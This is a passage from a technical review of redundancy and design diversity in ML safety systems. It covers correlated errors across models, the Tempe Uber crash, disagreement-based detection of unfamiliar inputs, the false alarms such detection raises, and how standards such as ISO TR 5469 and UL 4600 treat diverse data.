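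The talk *N-Version Programming for ML Components* (2020) supports this with a mathematical model that divides each version into a part that is the same in all versions and a part that differs. A common cause can make the identical parts fail together, while the differing parts fail independently. The weight of the differing part is called the "diversity percentage". In one example, a speech recogniser is right 77.4 per cent of the time and becomes less reliable as permanent faults accumulate. With a diversity percentage of 50 and a rule that accepts an answer from any two agreeing versions, adding versions always helped, up to the maximum of 64. When a majority had to agree, adding versions helped only up to a certain number of faults.

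The 50 per cent is an assumption, and Gujarati and colleagues themselves ask whether developers can achieve such diversity. Measured correlations suggest a much lower ceiling on the benefit. If a system averages the numerical estimates of N equally accurate versions, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the versions are worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.25, a hundred versions are worth 3.9 independent versions, and no number of versions is worth more than four. The formula does not apply exactly to votes, but shared errors limit those in a similar way.

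Language models offer a large-scale test because each company assembles its own training data, although much of it comes from the same public web. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

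Using models from different developers also does not guarantee different errors on factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than comparable models from different companies, but only by about 7 percentage points on one collection of test results and 2 on another. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

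Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much such differences help when one model checks another. They counted how often pairs drawn from 15 models in five families accepted the same false claim, judging acceptance with simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, mainly because some models were much more accurate than others.

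Correlation matters more when errors are rare. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint errors by about a sixth. If each accepts only 1 per cent, the same change reduces joint errors by more than a quarter, but at a correlation of 0.26 the two models still fail together about 27 times as often as independent ones would.

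Ron and colleagues, citing earlier work by Les Hatton, note that extra versions can be worth their cost even if they are not independent. The evidence for this is weaker with hundreds of versions. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, used as a panel of judges, provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

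## Rare and unfamiliar inputs: a fatal crash and warnings based on disagreement

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the vehicle's software interpreted her in the last six seconds before impact.

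The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor failures. Having several sensor types gave the system more time to react, because the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while she appears in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. But a single perception system merged the sensor data, classified each object and predicted its path.

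| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
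| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from the person's movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

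The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down at her phone. The NTSB gives her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

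The SUV had only one active system for interpreting the scene, so the crash did not test redundant AI versions, but it illustrates the difference between diverse sensors and diverse interpretations. A second program with the same rules about crosswalks and tracking could have made the same mistake, even with its own radar. The SUV also had a different system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

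Pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk were also not especially rare. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians. Uber trained its operators for this situation, but the software made no proper allowance for it.

### Three kinds of difficult input

To protect a car against difficult inputs, a designer first has to know what makes them difficult. Glare or a parked van may obscure the view from one position, fog may affect every camera on the car, and an object or behaviour may be missing from the training data of every version.

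| Source of difficulty | Another viewpoint | Another sensor type | Different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare or an obstacle affects one viewpoint | Helps if the second camera avoids the glare or can see past the obstacle | Often helps against glare, less often against an obstacle | Can help with partly hidden objects but not with fully hidden ones |
| Fog affects all cameras | Helps little | Helps if the fog affects the other sensor less | Helps while the images still contain some trace of the object |
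| An object or behaviour is missing from all training data | Helps little | May reveal that something is there, but not what it is or will do | Helps if the new data include it |

Designers cannot always treat these separately. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested camera-based detectors on stop signs, mainly in the CARLA simulator. Fog and low sun affected the detectors most, and performance fell further when bad weather coincided with an obstacle in front of the sign. A second camera might have a view past the obstacle, but fog would still degrade its images.

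The benefit of a second sensor type is easier to measure in ordinary driving. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors found 37.8 per cent of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6 per cent, only the lidar detector found 22.4 per cent, and neither found the remaining 31.2 per cent. For bicycles, the share that both missed was 46 per cent.

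Adding the camera to the lidar therefore raised the share of objects found from 60 to 69 per cent. If the two detectors had missed objects independently, only 21 per cent of objects would have been missed by both. The figures imply a correlation of 0.40 between their misses, higher than the 0.24 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between different views of a digit. The correlation grows with distance, from 0.16 for objects within 10 metres to 0.51 beyond 50 metres. A distant cyclist covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, and so is hard to detect with either sensor.

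The camera detector may have recognised some of the objects counted as missed in these figures but put them in the wrong place. Cao and colleagues count an object as found only if the detector's box overlaps the true one sufficiently when seen from above, and a camera measures distance less precisely than a lidar. The figures also do not show results for fog separately, and the two sensors could compare quite differently there.

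Vassilev and colleagues know of only one remedy for objects missing from the training data, which is to train on data that represent every possible road condition. They consider this very hard because collecting and labelling images is expensive and no collection is ever complete. Synthetic images are cheaper but can make performance on real roads worse. Since some gaps will always remain, designers also want the system to detect inputs that its training data did not cover.

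### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity

Redundant versions offer a simple way to do this. Training pushes all of them towards the same answers on the training images but doesn't force them to agree on other images. Suppose two networks have learned only from vertical traffic lights. One identifies a red light by its colour and the other by the position of the lit lamp. They agree on every vertical light but may disagree on a horizontal one, and the system can treat the disagreement as a warning.

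The method never compares the new image with the training images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that the method works only if the versions respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, which developers have to verify by experiment. If both networks had learned to rely on position, they could agree on a wrong answer. Methods such as D-BAT, which train versions to disagree on unlabelled images, are meant to prevent this.

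*Herds of Dumb Models* (Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández, 2024) proposes using many small, mediocre networks for this purpose. The idea comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority verdict becomes more reliable as jurors are added, provided that each juror judges independently and is right more often than not. To make the networks as independent as possible, Mc Guire and colleagues vary almost everything about them. A generator picks each network's layers and settings at random, each network learns from a random fifth of the training images, and in operation each receives altered copies of the input.

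They tested 128 such networks, divided into eight "herds" of 16. The networks came from a pool with an average accuracy of about 80 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A herd answers "I don't know" if its networks do not agree strongly enough, and the system accepts an answer only if all eight herds give it. On 300 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the system accepted 134 answers, all of them correct. Each herd on its own made between one and eight errors.

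Mc Guire and colleagues then gave the system 300 images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The system accepted answers for 15 of them. The researchers inspected these answers and judged that 11 were reasonable, because some classes overlap (both collections contain vehicles, for example), and that four were real errors.

The system rejected 95 per cent of unfamiliar images, which is a good result, but it also failed to answer 55 per cent of the ordinary ones, and Mc Guire and colleagues acknowledge that it rejects too much. They attribute the remaining errors to chance agreement rather than a common cause, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Each herd accepted about one unfamiliar image in seven. If the herds had done so independently, all eight would have accepted the same image about once in six million. Even four errors in 300 images therefore suggest that the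 herds, whose networks had all learned from samples of one collection, shared some weakness.

### Several checks on the input

A system can also examine the input more directly. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, propose running three checks on one network and combining their results by vote:

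- A *reject class* is an extra output that the network learns to use for images that belong to none of its normal classes.
- An *isolation forest* splits data at random values again and again. An unusual input tends to end up alone after only a few splits.
- A *local outlier factor* compares how densely the data lie around the input with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbours. An input in a much emptier area is probably unfamiliar.

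The last two checks examine the network's internal activity as it processes the image. The system can raise a warning when any one of the three checks detects a problem, or only when two do. Requiring two reduces false alarms but misses more problems. Pitale and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so it is unknown how often the three checks would fail on the same input. All three depend on the features that one network has learned to detect. If the network does not respond to the feature that makes an image unusual, its internal activity may resemble that for an ordinary image, and all three checks may miss the problem.

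In the NTSB timeline of the Tempe crash, the software's classification changed repeatedly within three seconds, which was a kind of disagreement between successive inputs. Instead of treating the changes as a warning, the software started over as if it had detected a new object. This suggests a different problem from the overconfidence that Pitale and colleagues use the crash to illustrate.

### Results under changed conditions

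Studies from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results on how well disagreement detects changed conditions. Most of them concern *deep ensembles*, which are groups of networks trained separately from different random starting values.

Disagreement worked fairly well as a warning on medical images. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three networks that outline tumours in brain scans. Disagreement between them rose by about 31 per cent when the scans were severely blurred and by about 23 per cent under another severe distortion, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. However, disagreement became slightly worse at showing where in the scan the errors were. The result was weaker for photographs. *Position* (2026) added noise to CIFAR-10 images and found that deep ensembles could hardly distinguish noisy images from ordinary ones.

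In a simulated robot task, disagreement even fell as errors rose. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. Prediction error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs, went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13 per cent, more than any physical change did.

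This happened because the networks ignored how the block had been moving. Each network received three successive images. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest, which removed all trace of motion, the predictions were almost as accurate as before. On the normal floor the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the networks had no reason to learn about its motion. Since none of them used the motion, it could not make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more diverse group of networks would not help unless its members also took the block's motion into account.

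Their experiment covers a single task, and the three networks had much less training than the published model they were based on, although that model also ignored the motion. The result still parallels the Tempe crash, where several versions that all discarded the woman's earlier positions might have agreed that she was standing still.

Comparing each prediction with what happened next worked better. The difference between the two roughly doubled on the slippery floor, but it can be measured only after the event. A car could use the same comparison on other road users. If the software keeps predicting that an object will stay still, and the object keeps getting closer to the car's lane, the car has a good reason to slow down.

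Disagreement also differs from uncertainty. If three versions each give a traffic light a 50 per cent chance of being red, they agree perfectly but are all uncertain. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) compared ranking answers for human review by disagreement with ranking them by the uncertainty of the versions' average prediction, which reflects both disagreement and each version's own uncertainty. When reviewers could check a tenth of all cases, the share of errors found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower with ranking by disagreement. These figures come from simulated data, not trained networks, but they are a reason to use the uncertainty of the average prediction as well.

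Neither measure is quite the same as unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that methods based on uncertainty conflate uncertainty with unfamiliarity. A blurred but ordinary red light can leave a network uncertain, while an object it has never seen can look so much like a familiar one that the network misclassifies it with high confidence.

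### The false-alarm problem

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a car's inputs are unfamiliar, and its versions disagree on 80 per cent of those and on 3 per cent of ordinary inputs, with each disagreement triggering a warning. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are unfamiliar and produce 800 warnings. The other 999,000 produce 29,970. Only about 2.6 per cent of the 30,770 warnings concern unfamiliar inputs, and 200 unfamiliar inputs produce no warning.

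If the car processes ten images a second, it receives a warning roughly every three seconds on average. The versions would have to disagree on only 0.08 per cent of ordinary inputs for half of the warnings to concern unfamiliar ones.

The next table applies the same calculation to other rules. The rows for three checks assume that each check has the rates in the example and that the checks err independently. The last row uses the results of Mc Guire and colleagues and counts every image without an accepted answer as a warning.

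| Rule for raising a warning | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of warnings that concern unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Any one of three checks | 99.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| At least two of three checks | 89.6% | 0.26% | 25% |
| No agreement among eight herds | 95% | 55% | 0.17% |

Requiring two of three independent checks to agree is better than a single check in every respect. But if the three checks always gave the same result, the vote would be no better than one of them. Real checks will fall between these two cases. A warning from the herds is very weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar, because the system rejects so many ordinary images. An acceptance is more informative, since only about one accepted image in 9,000 would be unfamiliar, compared with one in 1,000 before the check.

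A warning about an ordinary input can still be useful, because when two versions classify the same light differently, at least one is wrong, and it may be the one the car would otherwise have followed. But a car that brakes hard every three seconds is unusable, and its developers will be tempted to make it ignore some warnings, as Uber did with its one-second delay.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a similar trade-off for a single camera detector. The detector can miss fewer objects if it also reports those it is less confident about. With misses kept to 20 per cent in each kind of bad weather and at night, it produced between 1.6 and 117 false detections per image, depending on the conditions. A single confidence threshold for all weather failed in fog.

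### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

When all versions make the same error, their outputs agree, so comparing them gives no warning. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that all models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no method based on agreement can detect these errors.

The disagreement measure that Vassilev and colleagues use can fail to reveal such an error. They run several detectors on an image, set any confidence in a stop sign below 0.2 to zero, and take the standard deviation of the results. If four of five detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the standard deviation is 0.36. It is zero if all five report the sign with that confidence, but also if all five miss it in fog. Vassilev and colleagues also calculate the average confidence, which distinguishes these last two cases in a test where the sign is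 known to be there. On the road, however, the average is also zero when there is no sign, so it can't show that the detectors have missed one.

Gorbett and colleagues describe how large this blind spot can be when two models judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept the same false claim lies between

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and min(p₁, p₂).

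If one model is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs and the other on 5 per cent, and they err independently, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent of inputs. Disagreement then exposes nine tenths of the better model's errors. In the worst case, both are wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and disagreement exposes none of the better model's errors. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the right answers.

Contradictions can reveal some of these errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error. This test misses models that consistently get the comparison the wrong way round, because they do not contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled examples to recognise shared errors from the models' internal activity. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement up to 82 per cent of the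 time on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 65 per cent of the time on new ones, where guessing would achieve 50. The detector was weakest on unfamiliar data, where a system would need it most.

Checks that compare the input with the training data, like the isolation forest, might still raise a warning when all versions agree. But Li and colleagues find that these checks have a similar flaw, because an input can differ greatly from the training data in harmless ways, or closely resemble the training data and still belong to a new class.

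### What a system can do after a warning

After a warning, a system can reject the versions' output instead of acting on it, but this is safe only if the system has a safe alternative. A reactor can shut down, but a moving car cannot just do nothing. In simulated drives by Wen and colleagues, a car whose two models disagreed kept its speed and steering, and often hit the vehicle ahead.

Mc Guire and colleagues see "I don't know" as a way to bring a system into a safe state. Arizona's rules for vehicles without a human driver use the term *minimal risk condition* for a reasonably safe state after a failure, such as a complete stop. Stopping takes distance, however, and the car has to be able to use that distance safely. By a formula that Vassilev and colleagues use for a comfortable stop, a car with a reaction time of one second travels

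s/3.6 + s²/(250f)

metres before it stands still, where s is its speed in kilometres per hour and f is the friction of the road. At 72 km/h, about the speed of the SUV in Tempe, this is 48 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 103 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Each further second spent confirming a warning adds 20 metres.

In Tempe, the classification had already changed twice when the SUV was still about 80 metres away. A car that stopped for every such change would often stop unnecessarily, but slowing down is much less disruptive and may be enough. In most of Volvo's simulations, the SUV avoided the woman because braking gave her time to walk out of its path. A car can therefore slow gently after a first warning and brake harder if the disagreement persists or the object comes closer. This is less suitable on a motorway, where unexpected slowing can cause a crash.

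Handing control to a human takes more time than stopping does. The Uber operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the system first alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but it also described prolonged inattention as a typical effect of supervising automation. Operators who rarely have to intervene are unlikely to be ready when needed, and they will soon stop responding to warnings if they receive a false one every few seconds.

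Warnings are also useful after the drive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends using newly discovered situations to revise both the conditions in which a system may operate and the evidence for its safety. Developers can also add the flagged images to the training data, though this will not help with situations in which all the versions agreed on a wrong answer.

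When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, the software no longer delayed emergency braking, and Volvo's braking system stayed on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 20 metres on dry asphalt.

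## How safety guidance for AI treats diverse data

Most research guidance, industry standards and regulators' papers on AI safety favour redundancy in general terms, but few discuss the data that the redundant versions receive or learn from. Some of the most specific advice is in a set of research notes from 2020.

### The TIGARS recommendations

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) present the results of TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on self-driving vehicles, in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They advise developers to plan for diversity from the start and to weigh it against the added complexity and openings for attackers. The options they consider practicable include diverse training sets, different model architectures and different development tools. For sensors, they recommend devices from several manufacturers on independent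 channels.

They also warn developers not to assume that failures are independent, and advise them to estimate the correlation from experimental data where possible. The warning comes from experiments with conventional software, in which a diverse system failed on average ten to a hundred times less often than a single program. The letter experiment of Gottschalk and colleagues suggests that neural networks may gain much less from diversity.

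The project's test vehicle, a converted golf cart, measured distances with a stereo camera and a lidar. It relied on the lidar's measurements and used the camera's to check them. The lidar also had to cover the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests it sometimes missed obstacles there or misjudged their distance. Neither sensor was therefore reliable in that area, even though the two work by different physical principles.

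Earlier simulator tests had not revealed this problem. The simulated lidar ran too slowly, so the team had used only the part of its view within 15 degrees of straight ahead. The laboratory was small and the team had scaled down all distances, so nobody can infer from the laboratory tests how often the cart would miss an obstacle outdoors.

The project's evidence on diverse training data is more limited. For a model car, the team trained one network to steer on straights and another on corners, and a third network chose between them. This arrangement clearly outperformed a single network in offline tests, although the third network sometimes chose the wrong one. But the two steering networks never check each other's answers, so the result is not evidence about whether redundant networks would fail together.

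Bloomfield and colleagues trained a model to recognise attacks on a computer network, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 cases that it had previously got right. By these figures, about 1,700 errors remained, and nearly half of them were new. They call these new errors *regression faults*. Retraining a camera network could similarly make it miss objects that it previously recognised and that the lidar also misses, even if its average accuracy improves. The project did not test whether this happens.

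These recommendations bind nobody, but the University of York continues to publish them as practical guidance, in Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, *Mitigating potential deviations*.

### Standards and regulators

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), goes further on diverse data than the other official texts. It was published in January 2024 and was still the current edition in August 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. As a technical report, TR 5469 offers information and advice but sets no requirements. It advises combining redundancy with diversity, and its list of ways to do so includes different training data, separate labelling rules and "diversity of sensing". Unlike the US nuclear criteria, it does not rank kinds of sensing by how much they differ.

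TR 5469 also describes a technique similar to Ammann and Knight's retry block. In its table of software techniques, it notes that retrying a calculation can make an AI result more robust, because slight changes in the input provide "a kind of redundancy". One annex uses the term "data diversity" differently, to mean variety within a single data set, which a developer can achieve while still training every version on the same images.

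The advice on evidence is less convincing. TR 5469 says that developers who rely on redundancy in a safety argument should use simulation to show that the networks have no common-cause failures. A simulation can reveal such failures, but finding none only limits how frequent they can be under the simulated conditions. The conditions simulated for the golf cart, for example, did not include the lidar's full view. TR 5469 also describes independently trained models as unlikely to fail on the same test cases, citing the *NV-DNN* experiment. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations that contradict this as a general rule.

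A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, guidance and examples in three parts. A committee vote on the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026, which is the latest recorded step. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body, summarises the scope of the first part, which includes requirements on methods and architectures but does not mention diverse data.

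The main text for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that ISO approved for publication in October 2024 and that carmakers use alongside older safety standards. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) reports that two of those standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, treat design diversity as best practice. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 itself recommends redundancy against the weaknesses of neural networks. This is not a recommendation of diverse sensors or training sets, since a redundant system can consist of identical copies. The public summary and the clause headings on architecture and data in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) don't mention diverse sensors or training sets.

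ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument backed by evidence, including verification of the data sets. But it assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no such rates exist for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand control back to a human. Without these rates, engineers can measure how often two versions fail together but cannot tell whether that is rare enough.

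UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, takes a similar approach. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) announced the third edition, which was still the latest in June 2026. The standard calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe for a given use and environment. Its scope, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces, includes misleading sensor data and incomplete or biased training data. Developers therefore have to address the effects of bad data, but the scope does not call for using different data in redundant versions.

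The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also focuses on data quality. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), it asked for evidence that training data are complete and representative, and that a model will perform adequately on data it has not seen. Its more recent texts were still proposals when last published. Bailey (2025) reports that EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) released a third issue of its technical guidance for consultation in summer 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA's public descriptions of these texts do not mention differences between the data of redundant versions.

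### Two arguments from research

Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), the Barcelona researchers behind the altered-image software, had earlier given a broader reason for using redundant networks. In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, they argue that a neural network's behaviour is partly random and depends on its training data, and that both features conflict with functional safety standards. Conventional safety work traces each behaviour of a program back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for a network that learned from examples, and a second training run may produce different errors.

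Brando and colleagues use examples to show how redundancy and diversity can help reconcile the two. The group's later software, described in BSC's *Safexplain*, applies this idea by treating a wrong prediction like a random hardware fault, which should not be able to make the whole system fail on its own. The comparison is reasonable for errors that differ between training runs, but weaker for errors that come from a shared training set. Diversity can therefore contribute to a safety argument, but the developer still has to show how often the networks fail together.

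*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* borrows a stricter method from distributed computing. A Byzantine fault is one in which a component can misbehave in any way, including sending different answers to different partners. Three versions and a reliable voter can cope with one wrong answer. If the versions have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, they need at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, and 2f + 1 must approve a decision. Any two groups of that size share at least

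2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members. At least one shared member is therefore healthy, and since it will not approve two conflicting answers, the system cannot adopt both. With f = 1, this takes four models, three of which must agree.

The proposal guarantees agreement, but not a correct answer. It states that this guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than f models, and it recommends using different architectures and training data from different suppliers. It does not measure how well these choices prevent models from failing together.

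The proposal is also inconsistent about input diversity. Its protocol requires all models to receive the same input, yet the proposal suggests that a car's models could use different sensors. With different sensors, working models may disagree because they have different information. In one of the proposal's examples, four of five models classify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth as a person, and the car drives on. That is right if the fifth model is faulty, but wrong if it is the only one whose sensor has a clear view.

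### An example assessment of two cameras and two models

The following example assessment uses invented figures and is not a rule from any standard. A car has two cameras, each connected to its own model for reading traffic lights. The engineers first record what the two channels have in common.

| Part | How the channels differ | What could make both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 30 centimetres apart, but of the same type and behind one windscreen | Fog, darkness, low sun, a dirty windscreen |
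| Image processing | No difference, since one program prepares both images | Frozen images or wrong colours |
| Computers | Separate processors with one power supply | Loss of power |
| Training images | Collected in different cities | Situations missing from both collections |
| Labels | No difference, since one company labelled both collections by the same rules | Consistent labelling errors |
| Architectures | Different, but developed from the same pretrained network | Weaknesses of that network |

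They then test both channels on the same 100,000 lights, with both images of each light taken at the same moment. They count each light once, because successive images of one light would repeat the same error. The last column shows the number of joint errors expected if the channels failed independently within each condition.

| Condition | Lights tested | Left channel wrong | Right channel wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
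|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 89,700 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Clear night | 8,000 | 40 | 48 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Low sun | 1,500 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Fog | 500 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Snow | 300 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Fallen or tilted lights | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Both channels are wrong about 44 lights, or 0.044 per cent. This rate depends heavily on the weather in the test. In fog, both are wrong about 4 per cent of lights, and the right channel corrects only a fifth of the left channel's errors. On clear days and in low sun, it corrects nine tenths. If the car moved to a region where 5 per cent of lights are in fog instead of 0.5 per cent, the overall joint error rate would rise about fivefold, to 0.22 per cent.

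When both models misread a light, the engineers should also record whether they give the same wrong answer. For 15 lights in fog, only one model is wrong, so comparing the two outputs exposes the error. Both models misread another 20 lights, and if both report green for these, the car gets no warning.

To find out why the channels fail together, the engineers can run each model on the other camera's images. If the left model also misreads the right camera's images of most of these 20 lights, moving it to that camera would not help. If the right model also misreads the left camera's images, replacing the left model with it would not help either, though some other model might. If both happen, fog is the likely common cause, and the engineers could test a radio message from the traffic light as a third source.

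The written assessment should state the limits of the test. Twenty joint errors among 500 lights in fog are compatible with a true rate between about 2.5 and 6 per cent. The absence of joint errors in snow rules out only rates above about 1 per cent. The engineers have no evidence on fallen lights, on fog at night or on a fault in the shared image-processing program. They also have to repeat the whole test whenever they retrain either model, because the retrained model may start to fail on the same lights as the other.
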